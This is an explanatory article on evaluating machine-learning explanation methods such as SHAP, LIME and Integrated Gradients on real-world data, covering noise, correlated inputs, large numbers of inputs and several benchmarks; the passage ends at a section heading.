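# End-to-end tests of explanation methods on real-world data

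## What an end-to-end test of an explanation method is

A machine-learning model takes inputs, such as the pixels of a photograph, the words of a message or the entries in a patient's record, and returns an output, such as a category, a probability or a predicted quantity. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs on example data come close to the right answers. The trained model can be very accurate even when nobody, including its developers, can say why it gave a particular output. An explanation method is a procedure meant to produce an account of why a trained model gave the output it did.

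A common type of explanation is a feature attribution, which scores how much each input, or "feature", contributed to one output. If a model puts a patient's risk of stroke at 30%, an attribution might credit 12 percentage points of that to blood pressure and 5 to age, and subtract 3 for regular exercise. When researchers score the inputs over a whole dataset instead, they usually call the scores feature importance. In an end-to-end test, researchers apply a method that produces such scores to a realistic model and real data, where noise, correlated inputs and large numbers of inputs occur together, and judge only the final result.

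Four methods appear often in such tests, and *xai_evals* (Seth, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) includes all of them in a software package for comparing explanations.

- **LIME** makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's output on each, and fits a simple model to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of the simple model are the scores.
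- **SHAP** estimates Shapley values, which come from a rule in game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The rule adds the inputs one at a time, notes how much the output changes as each arrives, and averages that change over all the possible orders.
- **Integrated Gradients** starts from a neutral input, such as an all-black image, and moves in small steps towards the real one. It averages the output's sensitivity to each input along the way and multiplies by the distance that input moved.
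- **Grad-CAM** works on image models that scan a picture for patterns. It takes the pattern maps from a late layer of the model, weights each by its effect on the score for the chosen category, and adds them into a coarse heat map.

Suppose a model returns 80 for a patient with both a cough and a fever, and 0 for everyone else. If we start with neither symptom and add the cough first, the output stays at 0, and adding the fever then raises it by 80 points. In the reverse order, the cough raises it by 80. The Shapley rule averages each symptom's contribution over the two orders, so each gets 40 points.

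### Functional tests and end-to-end tests

*Compare-xAI* (Belaid, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2022) divides tests of explanation methods into functional tests and portability tests. A functional test checks one requirement, usually on a small synthetic dataset with few inputs, so that the tester knows what to expect. One example is the cough-and-fever model, which is trained on 20,000 synthetic rows to reproduce the rule. Since the two symptoms have identical roles in the rule, a method passes if it gives them equal scores. Other researchers call this kind of test a unit test, as in *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark that compares attributions with known scores in one small case at a time.

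Functional tests can also use real data. In MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, some pixels near the edge are black in every image, so they can't help a model tell the digits apart. Belaid and colleagues score a method by the share of these constant pixels that it marks as irrelevant. This test still checks a single requirement with a known answer.

A portability test applies an explanation method to a real-world model, where the method has to cope with several difficulties at once. Belaid and colleagues object that researchers use these tests to claim that a method is broadly applicable, not to show that its explanations are good. They add that the large number of such tests in the literature makes methods hard to compare, presumably because each paper uses its own model and data. But a portability test can also assess the quality of explanations. For example, an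 experimenter can hide a known pattern in real medical scans and check whether the method finds it.

The vocabulary is a trap here. Belaid and colleagues also write that a functional test runs the method "from end to end", by which they mean that the tester treats the method as a black box, putting a model in and reading an explanation off without inspecting the steps between. Almost any test is end to end in that sense. In what follows, "end-to-end test" means only a test on a real task, which is their portability test. (They use "portability" in a second way as well, for the range of model types that a method can handle.)

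Their own benchmark has only functional tests. The 2022 preprint reports more than 16 methods and 22 tests, but the version published in 2023 reports 13 methods and 11 tests. All figures below are from the preprint.

Belaid and colleagues took the tests from earlier papers and kept one for each requirement. They threw out any test in which two opposite explanations could both be right. They preferred tests that check for a pattern, such as input A outranking input B, to tests that check for exact scores. They ran each test once, with every method on its default settings, to imitate what an ordinary data scientist does. Each run gave a score from 0 to 1. They averaged the scores within each of five categories, then averaged the five results into an overall score they call comprehensibility.

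No method passed every test. Half of the methods had similar overall scores, between 0.70 and 0.85, but the gap between a method's best and worst category averaged 71.9 percentage points. The table gives four rows from the preprint's sample of results, in percent. Kernel SHAP is a version of SHAP that works on any model, MAPLE combines local linear models with decision trees, and the random baseline assigns scores at random. The last column is recalculated from the other figures.

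| Method | Fidelity (matches the model) | Fragility (resists attack) | Stability (resists small changes) | Simplicity (easy to reason from) | Stress (copes with large data) | Published overall score | Mean of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 100.0 | 11.1 | 85.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 79.3 | 79.3 |
| LIME | 89.0 | 0 | 99.7 | 98.5 | 40.9 | 82.0 | 65.6 |
| MAPLE | 60.0 | 11.1 | 100.0 | 0 | 25.5 | 49.2 | 39.3 |
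| Random baseline | 12.9 | 50.0 | 30.7 | 0 | 33.3 | 31.7 | 25.4 |

The published overall scores match the category scores only if one leaves out every zero. Leaving them out puts LIME ahead of Kernel SHAP, but LIME falls well behind if its zero for fragility is counted.

The fragility column is also odd because the random baseline does best. The test uses COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants in Florida, and a model rigged to hide its reliance on race. A method gets full marks if it still ranks race as the most important input. The rigging pushes race down the rankings that LIME and Kernel SHAP produce, while a random ranking sometimes puts race near the top by luck.

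### From a task to a score

End-to-end tests follow much the same steps whatever the explanation method. The experimenters choose a task and a dataset, then train a model or use one that is already trained. They run each explanation method on the model. They choose something to judge the results against, which may be a reference explanation that the test treats as correct, or an outcome, such as the model's accuracy after the top-ranked inputs are removed. Then they score the results and compare the methods.

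*EXACT* (2024), a platform for benchmarking explanation methods, follows this order: training, explanation, and comparison with a known answer. *OpenXAI* supplies most of the parts ready-made, including real datasets, trained models, 22 quality measures and public leaderboards.

Each step involves a choice that can change the result. A poorly trained model may not have learned a clear pattern for a method to find. Scoring leaves even more room for choice. Dembinsky's *Unifying VXAI* reviewed 362 publications on the evaluation of explanations and sorted their measures into 41 groups.

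The choice of reference matters most because it determines what the score means. A reference can describe what matters in the data, such as the outline of a tumour in a scan. It can also describe what the model uses, whether or not the model is right about the world. A test against this second kind of reference measures faithfulness.

These references conflict whenever a model relies on the wrong thing. Suppose one hospital has sicker patients and prints a label in the corner of its X-rays, so a model learns to detect pneumonia partly from that label. An explanation that highlights the label is faithful to the model but will score badly against a radiologist's drawing of the diseased lung. An explanation that highlights the lung will score well, even though it will mislead anyone deciding whether to trust the model.

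References about the data are easier to get. Experts can draw them, or experimenters can build them into the data, as in the datasets of *EXACT*, which include two synthetic image sets and one based on magnetic resonance scans. But a built-in answer describes the model only if the model learned to use the built-in pattern. High accuracy makes this likely but doesn't prove it, because the data may contain another pattern that predicts the right answer.

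Researchers need explanation methods because they can't directly read off what a large network uses. They therefore have to approximate a reference about the model, typically by changing or removing an input and recording how the output changes. Belaid and colleagues raise an objection to this when discussing another benchmark, xAI-Bench, which correlates the score a method gives each input with an estimate of that input's contribution to the output. The true explanation of a model could differ somewhat from that estimate, in which case a correct method would lose points.

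Tests also differ in how they involve people. In a test without people, a program computes the score from the model, the data and the explanation. In a test with people on a simplified task, volunteers look at explanations and do a quick task, such as guessing what the model will output next. In a test with experts on their real task, radiologists might read scans with the model's help while experimenters record how good their diagnoses are. Some of the radiologists should see the model's output without an explanation, so that the experimenters can separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the output.

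Tests with people cost more. Belaid and colleagues left them out of their benchmark, though they accept that such tests can measure whether a method helps its users. They also note that critics may call the results subjective. Usefulness is also a different property from faithfulness, since an explanation can help people decide well without being faithful, and a faithful one can be too complicated to use.

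### The checks in one method paper

Researchers who propose a new explanation method usually test it in the same paper, so the people choosing the tests often have a method to promote. *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (Sengupta, Khadka and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of such a set of tests. Its method, ExCIR, scores each input's importance over a whole dataset from 0 to 1. The score is supposed to reflect how closely the input moves with the model's output. Because ExCIR needs only a table of inputs and outputs, with no further runs of the model, it took about 2 milliseconds on a dataset where Kernel SHAP took 37 seconds.

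The paper addresses eight questions using 1,186 recordings of brain activity (EEG) from people with normal cognition, mild impairment or dementia; several sets of images; newsgroup posts; and simulated vehicle sensor readings. Much of the argument relies on the vehicle data, and because those data are simulated, that part of the evidence is not strictly end to end.

One check keeps only the top-ranked inputs to see whether they are enough for the task. For the EEG data, the same kind of network was retrained on just the inputs that each method ranked highest. With six of the 23 inputs, the network reached 62.7% accuracy using ExCIR's selection and 56.2% using SHAP's. With eight, it reached 65.1% and 56.2%. On the vehicle data, ExCIR did better with six inputs, and the methods tied with eight. The EEG gap counts in ExCIR's favour, but it is mostly evidence about the data, because a retrained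 network is a new model and the inputs that suffice for it may not be the ones the original model used.

The opposite check removes the top-ranked inputs and measures how fast the model's output deteriorates, summarised as an area under a curve, where smaller is better. One table gives 0.30 for ExCIR on the vehicle data, 0.40 for SHAP and 0.41 for LIME. But in a later table, which adds significance tests, SHAP did significantly better than ExCIR both on removal and on keeping the top inputs, by the sign rule in the caption. The text beside that table nevertheless reports an advantage for ExCIR. ExCIR did not differ significantly on either check from a substitute for SHAP that needs less computation. The paper treats removal as a secondary diagnostic because the curves depend on choices such as the value that replaces a removed input, and it bases its argument for ExCIR on speed and a measure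 of shared information. That may be sensible, but the paper gives this reason next to the unfavourable results.

The noise test checked whether the ranking stays the same when random noise is added to the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. The noise lowered the model's accuracy from 95.1% to 89.9%, but the ranking did not change. A method that returned the same ranking for every model would also pass this test, so stability supports a method only when there is also evidence that the ranking is right.

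Correlation is harder to test. A direct check would raise the correlation between inputs step by step and record when the ranking fails. In their main experiments, Sengupta and colleagues leave the correlations unchanged and test whether scoring related inputs as a group keeps the method from splitting credit among them. On the vehicle data, the single inputs are almost tied, with braking first at 0.127 and battery voltage tenth at 0.111. The group scores are much more spread out, from 0.428 for "control" to 0.114 for "speed". The researchers defined the groups themselves and had no reference for how much credit each should receive, so the wider spread makes the ranking clearer but doesn't show that it is more correct.

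They also chose the datasets, the default cut-off of eight top inputs and the five-point scale on which ExCIR averages above 4.8. There is nothing improper in this, and most method papers do the same. But a set of checks that the inventors choose can miss something basic, and here it may have done. The paper's definition of the score simplifies to

score = (n/2)(x̄ − ȳ)² ÷ [Sx + Sy + (n/2)(x̄ − ȳ)²]

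where n is the number of rows in the table, x̄ is the average of the input, ȳ is the average of the output, and Sx and Sy measure how widely each one scatters around its own average. Every term describes one column or compares the two averages. No term pairs the input's value in a row with the output in the same row. So one can shuffle the input's values among the rows, which destroys any connection with the output, and the score will not move. The authors' own toy example has inputs 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, outputs 0.8, 1.1, 0.9, 1.3, 1.5 and a score of 0.426. Reverse the order of the inputs, so that they tend to fall as the output rises, and the score is still 0.426.

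*Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025), which introduced ExCIR, defines the score differently, as roughly the share of joint movement in which input and output move in the same direction. Both that version and the squared correlation used in some of the 2026 proofs depend on how inputs are paired with outputs. It is unclear which formula produced the published rankings. The noise check cannot tell us, because mild noise that averages out to zero hardly changes a column's average, so a score that ignored the pairing would pass easily. A functional test could tell us by shuffling one column, which changes the pairing but not the average.

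## How noise, correlation and many inputs distort explanations

Shuffling one column is a good test because nothing else changes, but an end-to-end test lacks that advantage. In a medical record or a photograph, the measurements are noisy, many inputs are correlated, and there may be thousands of inputs. Any of these can distort an explanation even when the method's code works as intended.

### Noise

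Noise comes in several forms. An instrument may add random error to a useful input. Other inputs may carry no useful information. Some answers in the training data may be wrong, which researchers call label noise.

Measurement error can make the best model rely on an input that has no connection with the target, the quantity that the model should predict. Suppose one microphone picks up a speaker along with the hum of a fan, while another stands beside the fan and picks up only the hum. Call the speaker's signal z, which is either +1 or −1, and the hum n:

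x1 = z + n

x2 = n

The best model is x1 − x2, because the hum cancels and leaves z. The fan microphone, x2, gets a weight of −1, equal in magnitude to the other microphone's, even though x2 alone predicts z no better than chance. Statisticians call an input like x2 a suppressor.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) starts from this two-input case and derives how common explanation methods behave on a more general version. The simple version already shows the pattern. Suppose z is 1 and the hum is 3, so the inputs are 4 and 3 and the output is 1. A method that scores inputs by the gradient, the change in output per unit change in input, gives 1 and −1. A method that replaces each input in turn with its average, zero, gives 4 and −3, because the output falls by 4 without x1 and rises by 3 without x2.

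The suppressor's weight also has no upper limit. If the fan microphone recorded the hum at half volume, the best model would be x1 − 2x2, which gives x2 twice the weight of x1 even though only x1 contains information about the speaker.

Methods that measure how much accuracy the model loses also give x2 a nonzero score. Deleting x2 from the model leaves the hum in the output, which raises the average squared error from zero to the variance of the hum. Shuffling x2 among the rows raises the error by twice as much, because the output then contains the original hum minus an unrelated one. Wilming and colleagues find the same factor of two in their general formulas. One of the methods they study does give the suppressor a score of zero. It scores each input by its covariance with the model's output, which here is z, and the hum does not covary with z.

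Whether the other methods have made a mistake depends on the reference they are compared with. Wilming and colleagues count an input as important only if it has a statistical association with the target, and x2 has none. But the model uses x2, and its accuracy would drop if someone unplugged the fan microphone, so a faithful explanation has to mention it. A method that credits the suppressor will therefore score higher on a test that removes inputs and measures the change in accuracy, but lower on a test against a reference about the data.

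*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) accepts that the best possible model may rely on suppressors, but questions how people can use the resulting explanation. A doctor may not see how the highlighted input relates to the disease. Advice on how to alter the model's output may be to change something that has no effect on the real-world target. These objections are strong when the user wants to learn about the disease, but much weaker when an engineer is checking which sensors a model depends on.

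#### Suppressors in images

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that many popular methods performed poorly on artificial data with suppressors, but it covered only linear problems. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extended the work to neural networks and non-linear tasks. Its generated images are 64 by 64 pixels, which makes 4,096 inputs, and there are 40,000 images for each combination of task and background. Each image contains a T-shaped figure, an L-shaped figure or both, and the reference explanation is the set of pixels that the figures occupy.

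In two of the four tasks, the model has to distinguish a T in one corner from an L in the opposite corner. The figure is added to the background in one task and multiplied into it in the other. In the third task, the figures' position and rotation vary between images. In the fourth, both figures appear in every image, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the category depends on whether they match.

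The matching task shows a gap in Wilming and colleagues' criterion. Each pixel of the T is bright equally often in both categories, so by itself it has no association with the target, yet nobody could solve the task without looking at the T. Clark and colleagues widen the criterion to include inputs linked to the target by construction.

They used three backgrounds: white noise, in which every pixel varies independently; heavily smoothed white noise, in which neighbouring pixels are similar; and natural photographs. Smoothing turns pixels just outside the figure into suppressors. These pixels carry no information about the category, but they share noise with pixels inside the figure, so a model can use them to cancel that noise.

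Sixteen explanation methods were then applied to models of three types, all with at least 80% accuracy. In most cases the methods scored lower on smoothed backgrounds than on white noise. For the moving figures and the matching task with smoothed backgrounds, nearly all of the methods scored below a Laplace filter, a standard edge detector that uses only the image, not the model. The explanations were also quite different for models that solved the same task.

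The backgrounds are hard to compare directly because Clark and colleagues set the strength of the figure separately for each combination so that the models could reach 80%. White and smoothed backgrounds had the same figure strength only in the matching task. An edge detector can also easily find a sharp figure on a smooth background. The filter's success still shows that a map can score well on this benchmark without describing the model at all.

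#### Irrelevant inputs

*ChaosMining* (2024) studies data in which a few useful inputs are mixed with many irrelevant ones. Its simplest datasets come from 15 mathematical formulas, each with one to ten useful inputs, plus 100 irrelevant inputs by default. In its image data, a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels replaces part of a background of 224 by 224, so only about 2% of the pixels matter. In its audio data, one of ten channels carries a spoken command.

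The benchmark compares four methods: the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT (which passes contributions backwards through the network) and ablation (which replaces inputs with zero). The plain gradient, the simplest of the four, was usually the best at picking out the useful inputs. But when the researchers compared each method's scores with the exact values its definition gives for the true formula, Integrated Gradients did best and the plain gradient did worst.

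A likely reason is that Integrated Gradients scales each input's score by its distance from the starting point, which was zero in these experiments, and the formulas' inputs also centre on zero. An input that matters a great deal to the formula can therefore get a low score in a row where its value is near zero. That score is correct by the method's definition, but it hurts the method in a test of finding the useful inputs.

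*ChaosMining* also seems to contradict *XAI-TRIS* about backgrounds. In *ChaosMining*, both the models and the explanation methods did better when the background was a photograph of flowers than when it was random noise. But the two benchmarks build their images differently. In *ChaosMining*, the small photograph replaces the background pixels, so it contains no background noise for the surrounding pixels to cancel. Most *XAI-TRIS* tasks add the figure to the background. Background structure can make an explanation worse when it creates suppressors, but may be harmless or even helpful otherwise.

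A more direct measure is the share of the total score that lands on irrelevant inputs. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) reports this share for datasets in which 15 of the 20 inputs are pure noise, so a method that spread its scores evenly would put 75% of the total on noise. A high share still doesn't prove that the method is at fault, because a network can memorise accidental patterns in irrelevant inputs, and a faithful explanation of that network should then give those inputs some of the score. This may partly explain why all four methods in *ChaosMining* did better when the model predicted better.

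### Correlation

When two inputs carry nearly the same information, it isn't obvious which should get the credit. Shapley values make the problem precise. Let v(S) be the model's output when one knows only the inputs in the set S. With d inputs in total, the Shapley value of input j is

φj = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of inputs in S and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. The second bracket is the change in output when j joins the set. The first is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before j. For two inputs this reduces to the average over two orders in the cough-and-fever example.

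The formula does not specify how to compute v(S). A model needs a value for every input, so evaluating it with only some inputs known means filling in the rest and averaging the outputs. Marginal Shapley values fill in the unknown inputs from the data without regard to the known ones, as if the inputs were independent. Conditional Shapley values fill them in with values that tend to occur alongside the known ones.

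Suppose the model is f = x1, so it ignores x2. Both inputs follow a standard normal distribution, and their correlation is 0.9. We want to explain the model's output when both inputs equal 1.

| What one knows | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| Neither input | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both inputs | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row differs. For normal variables with this correlation, x1 averages 0.9 when x2 is 1. The marginal calculation instead uses x1's overall average of 0.

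- **Marginal values:** x1 gets ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1, and x2 gets ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.
- **Conditional values:** x1 gets ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.9) = 0.55, and x2 gets ½(0.9 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.45.

So the conditional method gives almost half of the credit to an input that the model never uses.

#### Which values are right

The case for marginal values is that an explanation of a model should describe that model. Changing x2 while holding x1 fixed never changes the output, so on this view x2 should get no credit. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) reports that Merrick and Taly find it paradoxical to give such an input credit. Gnasso (2026) develops conditional values in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, but grants that marginal values have a principled causal interpretation, since they describe what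 happens to the output when someone intervenes on an input.

Marginal values, however, are computed by filling in inputs as if they were independent, which creates combinations that hardly ever occur. In the worked case, when x1 is 1, x2 averages 0.9 with a standard deviation of about 0.44. A value of −1 for x2 is ordinary by itself, but when x1 is 1 it lies more than four standard deviations from that average. This is harmless when the model is simply x1, but a neural network may return almost anything for such an out-of-distribution input, and the explanation then averages in those outputs.

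Supporters of conditional values want to keep to realistic combinations of inputs, and some of them find it useful to give credit to inputs the model doesn't use. Suppose a lender removes ethnicity from a model but keeps the applicant's postcode. A conditional explanation can show that ethnicity still predicts the model's decisions, while a marginal explanation gives it zero credit. However, conditional values require a model of how all the inputs depend on one another, and any error in that model passes into the explanation.

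*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither marginal nor conditional values are right in general. A person who wants to know why a model refused a loan needs marginal values, while a biologist who wants to know which genes are connected with a disease may be better off with conditional ones. This seems right, because the two sides of the dispute are asking different questions, so the designers of a test have to state which question it is meant to answer. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), the two definitions of v agree only when the inputs are independent, which real inputs rarely are.

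Software can hide the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement* (2026) notes that the popular package shap mainly estimates marginal values, while the package shapr estimates conditional ones. Two analysts can therefore report different "Shapley values" for the same model without either having made an error.

#### Other ways to divide the credit

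*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) offers a compromise by reporting the part that comes from the model separately from the part that comes from dependence between inputs. In the worked case, x2 could have a contribution of 0 from the model and 0.45 from its correlation with x1. Reporting both is more informative than reporting either number alone, but it doubles the length of the explanation.

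Knowledge of causes allows another way to divide the credit. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) uses asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over the orders in which causes come before their effects. If x2 causes x1 in the worked case, x2 always comes first, so it gets 0.9 and x1 gets 0.1. If x1 causes x2, x1 gets everything. Correct arithmetic can thus give x2 a credit of 0, 0.45 or 0.9.

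Credit can also move away from an input that the model uses. *RelShap* (2026) analyses a model that adds two weighted inputs, where the first determines the second but not the other way round, as a postcode determines a region. The second input therefore adds no information once the first is known, and exactly half of its marginal credit passes to the first.

Conditional values also attribute part of the output to suppressors. In the microphone example, with inputs of 4 and 3, if the hum is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, the conditional values are about 0.71 for x1 and 0.29 for x2. The hum alone carries no information about the speaker's signal, but together with x1 it determines that signal exactly.

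#### Estimating conditional values

Recent work has made conditional values more practical and shown where they become unreliable. In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) estimate each v(S) by predicting the model's output from only the inputs in S. Training a separate neural network for every set would take too long, so they use TabPFN, a network already trained on more than 100 million artificial tables that can make predictions for a new table without retraining.

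The tests of TabPFN covered five real datasets. One describes abalone, a shellfish, with seven continuous measurements whose average correlation is 0.89. Assuming independence gave an error of 8.679, against about 1.14 for TabPFN. On a version with eight inputs, TabPFN was 3.3% more accurate than the previous best method and took about 4 minutes instead of roughly 12 hours, although the two ran on different hardware. TabPFN had less of an advantage on a wine dataset with an average correlation of 0.20, where the model being explained was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. When TabPFN handled each set of inputs separately, its error was between 0.129 and 0.145, hardly better than the 0.145 from assuming independence, while a random forest used in the same way reached 0.071.

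The error here is the average squared gap between the model's full output and the estimate of v(S), and the conditional average minimizes this gap by definition. The error of 8.679 therefore shows that marginal values approximate conditional ones badly when correlations are high, but it isn't evidence that marginal values are a bad explanation.

Gnasso adds confidence intervals to conditional values, which here measure importance over a whole dataset in units of variance. In one simulation, the model is 2x1 + x3, and an unused input x2 has a correlation of 0.8 with x1. By itself, x2 accounts for 64% of the variance of 2x1, or 2.56 out of 4. It adds nothing once x1 is known, so its average contribution is 1.28. The conditional method declared x2 significant in all 60 repetitions, while the marginal method, for which the true value is zero, did so in 5% of them.

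The intervals fail when correlation is very high. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. With a correlation of 0.9 between two of the five inputs, the intervals for those inputs contained it only 73% and 68% of the time, and more data did not fix the problem. Gnasso recommends scoring strongly correlated inputs as a group. A group score doesn't show which input in the group matters, but at a correlation of 0.9 it may not be possible to determine that reliably from the data.

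#### Raising the correlation step by step

Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) built XAI-Bench in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*. Belaid and colleagues criticised this benchmark for its approximate reference. Because Liu and colleagues generate the data, they know its exact distribution and can calculate conditional averages instead of estimating them. Users can set the number of inputs, their distribution and correlation, the rule that turns inputs into labels, and the type of model.

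Their faithfulness score is the correlation between a method's scores and the change in output when each input is replaced by its conditional average. On linear data with independent inputs, most methods scored above 0.9. Scores generally fell as the inputs became more correlated, and LIME's score dropped by as much as 90% when the correlation between inputs reached 0.99. With a non-linear rule and an input correlation of 0.5, shapr scored 0.80, SHAP 0.65 and LIME 0.52, while random scores got about zero.

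Some of this decline may come from the measure. In the worked case, replacing x1 with its conditional average changes the output by only 0.1 when the correlation is 0.9, and by 0.01 when it is 0.99. The other inputs can substitute for the missing one, so the reference changes shrink towards zero. The conditional reference also favours shapr, which is designed to estimate conditional values. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the choice between conditional and marginal measures depends on the application, and XAI-Bench offers both.

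#### Duplicated inputs

The extreme case of correlation is a duplicate, such as the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) propose ERI-R, a measure of how stable explanations are when inputs are redundant. They add a near-copy of an input, explain the output, and delete the copy's score from the explanation. They then merge the two inputs into one and explain the output again. The drift D is the distance between the two explanations, averaged over copies of varying closeness. ERI-R is 1 ÷ (1 + D), so a method whose explanation doesn't change scores 1.

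This favors one side in the dispute. Let x2 be an exact copy of x1, and let the model use only x1. Conditional values split the credit, 0.5 each, so deleting the copy's score leaves x1 with 0.5. If x1 were the only input, its value would be 1, so the drift is 0.5 and the score is 0.67. Marginal values give x1 the full 1 with or without the copy, so they score perfectly. But if the trained model averaged the two copies, marginal values would also split the credit and score 0.67. The result for marginal values therefore depends on how the model divides its weight between identical inputs.

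On EEG recordings, the redundancy drift was 0.91 for SHAP and 0.97 for Integrated Gradients, which correspond to scores of about 0.52 and 0.51. The MCIR method had a drift of exactly zero on every dataset, but according to a note, this is true by construction. As in the noise test of ExCIR, a constant explanation would also get a perfect score, which is why the researchers call reliability necessary for a useful explanation but not sufficient. A good redundancy score isn't even necessary, because conditional values fail the measure by doing what their supporters want.

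### Many inputs

Each input in the Shapley formula is either in the set or out of it, so d inputs form 2^d sets, and an exact calculation needs v for all of them. The 14 inputs of Olsen and Christensen's largest dataset give 16,384 sets, and 30 inputs give about 1.07 billion. With 30 inputs, a computer that ran the model a million times per second would need about 18 minutes to run it once per set, or about 30 hours if it averaged 100 filled-in versions of each set. With 50 inputs, one run per set would take more than 35 years. For the 4,096 pixels of an *XAI-TRIS* image, the number of sets has 1,234 digits.

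In practice, methods use a sample, for example by averaging over M random orders of the inputs instead of all of them. As Gnasso notes, the error then shrinks in proportion to 1/√M. Halving the error takes four times as many orders.

The same sampling error matters more when there are more inputs. Suppose an input's contribution varies from order to order with a standard deviation of 0.2. A sample of 100 orders gives a typical error of 0.2 ÷ √100 = 0.02. If five inputs share a total credit of 1, they average 0.2 each and the error hardly matters, but with 100 inputs the average falls to 0.01 and the error is twice the average score. Much of the ranking will then be due to chance, and running the method again will produce a different one.

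Better sampling can help. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement* draws sets of inputs without repeats, always includes the empty set and the full set, and estimates the remaining uncertainty. Avoiding repeats helps a lot when the sample covers a large part of the possible sets. With 12 inputs, 2,000 different sets are almost half of the total, but with 30 inputs they are about two in a million, so repeats would be rare anyway.

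Conditional values take extra work, because the dependence between inputs also has to be estimated from the data. Gnasso's method models the inputs in pairs. Eight inputs form 28 pairs and 100 inputs form 4,950, and Gnasso describes the approach as practical for dozens of inputs but computationally demanding from about 100. Grouping the inputs is again the recommended remedy.

Methods that don't use Shapley values avoid the 2^d problem. The plain gradient, for example, needs only one backward pass through the network, whatever the number of inputs. But large numbers of inputs still affect the model being explained. In *ChaosMining*, both the models' predictions and the explanations got worse as the number of irrelevant inputs grew.

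Computing time also limits the tests. XAI-Bench can compare a method with exact Shapley values, but the time needed to calculate them grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The two real datasets that Liu and colleagues imitate have 11 and 12 inputs. Exact values are therefore available mainly for small problems, where sampling error matters least.

### All three at once

Suppose that noise and correlation can each be low or high, and that the inputs can be few or many. These three difficulties combine into eight conditions. The table gives the scores of two invented methods in each condition. Noise is the only problem for method A. Method B copes with any single difficulty but fails when high correlation and many inputs occur together.

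| Noise | Correlation | Inputs | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Few | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| High | Low | Few | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Low | High | Few | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Low | Low | Many | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| High | High | Few | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| High | Low | Many | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Low | High | Many | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| High | High | Many | 0.55 | 0.55 |

A test on a real dataset gives only one row of the table. If the dataset is noisy and correlated and has many inputs, that is the last row, where both methods score 0.55. Cleaning the measurements would fix only method A, and removing redundant inputs would fix only method B, but a developer can't tell from the scores which to try.

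A full account of the eight combinations of noise, correlation and many inputs needs eight numbers: a starting score, an effect for each difficulty, and an extra effect, called an interaction, for each of the three pairs and for all three together. The score from one real dataset gives only one equation for these eight unknowns. A second real dataset adds another equation, but it usually also differs in subject, model and number of rows, which adds more unknowns.

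Testing each difficulty separately would not be enough either. The first four rows change at most one thing at a time, and method B scores 0.95 in all of them. It would pass every functional test for noise, correlation and large numbers of inputs, but still fail on the real data.

Even eight conditions are a simplification. Testing each difficulty at only two levels can miss a sudden drop in performance. In XAI-Bench, most methods explained linear regression models well up to a correlation of 0.75, so comparing 0 with 0.5 would have revealed little. The difficulties are also hard to vary independently, because adding correlated inputs makes each one more redundant even if the correlation setting stays the same. If every pair of inputs has a correlation of 0.5, one input accounts for 25% of another's variance, but with 100 such inputs, the other 99 together account for about 50%.

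Several experiments have varied more than one thing at a time, but none of the following runs the full set of eight.

- **XAI-Bench** varies one or two factors at a time, for example correlation together with the type of model or the rule behind the labels. The software would allow a user to vary more.
- ***XAI-TRIS*** combines every background with every task, so its methods face noise and correlation together. Its main experiments keep the number of pixels at 4,096.
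- ***ChaosMining*** changes one setting at a time in its formula data, including the number of irrelevant inputs and the amount of label noise. In its images it combines two types of background with fixed or random positions. It treats the useful and irrelevant inputs as independent, which leaves out suppressors.
- **Olsen and Christensen** raise the correlation from 0 to 0.9 and also try training sets of 100, 1,000 and 5,000 rows. They keep eight inputs and the same amount of label noise.

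Liu and colleagues suggest a way to run such experiments on data that resembles a real dataset. They took a wine dataset with 11 measurements, calculated how the measurements vary together, and generated artificial wines with the same pattern. They then assigned quality ratings using a model based on the most similar real wines. With such a copy, a researcher can raise or lower the correlations, and could also add measurement error or irrelevant inputs, then score the methods in each condition. The copy is imperfect because every artificial measurement follows a bell curve, whether or not the real one does. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, the distributions of the real and artificial measurements differed by 0.20 on average, which Liu and colleagues consider a good fit. They accept that a gap almost certainly remains between artificial and real data, and that closing it would mean giving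 up the exact reference.

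## Tests that remove inputs from real data

Removal tests use real data, so they have no exact reference to check an explanation against. The experimenter keeps the data and the trained model, removes the inputs that the explanation ranks highest, and measures how much the model's output degrades. If the explanation is faithful, removing those inputs should degrade the output more than removing any others. Because the test doesn't require a known right answer, it works on almost any model and dataset.

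### Deletion and insertion

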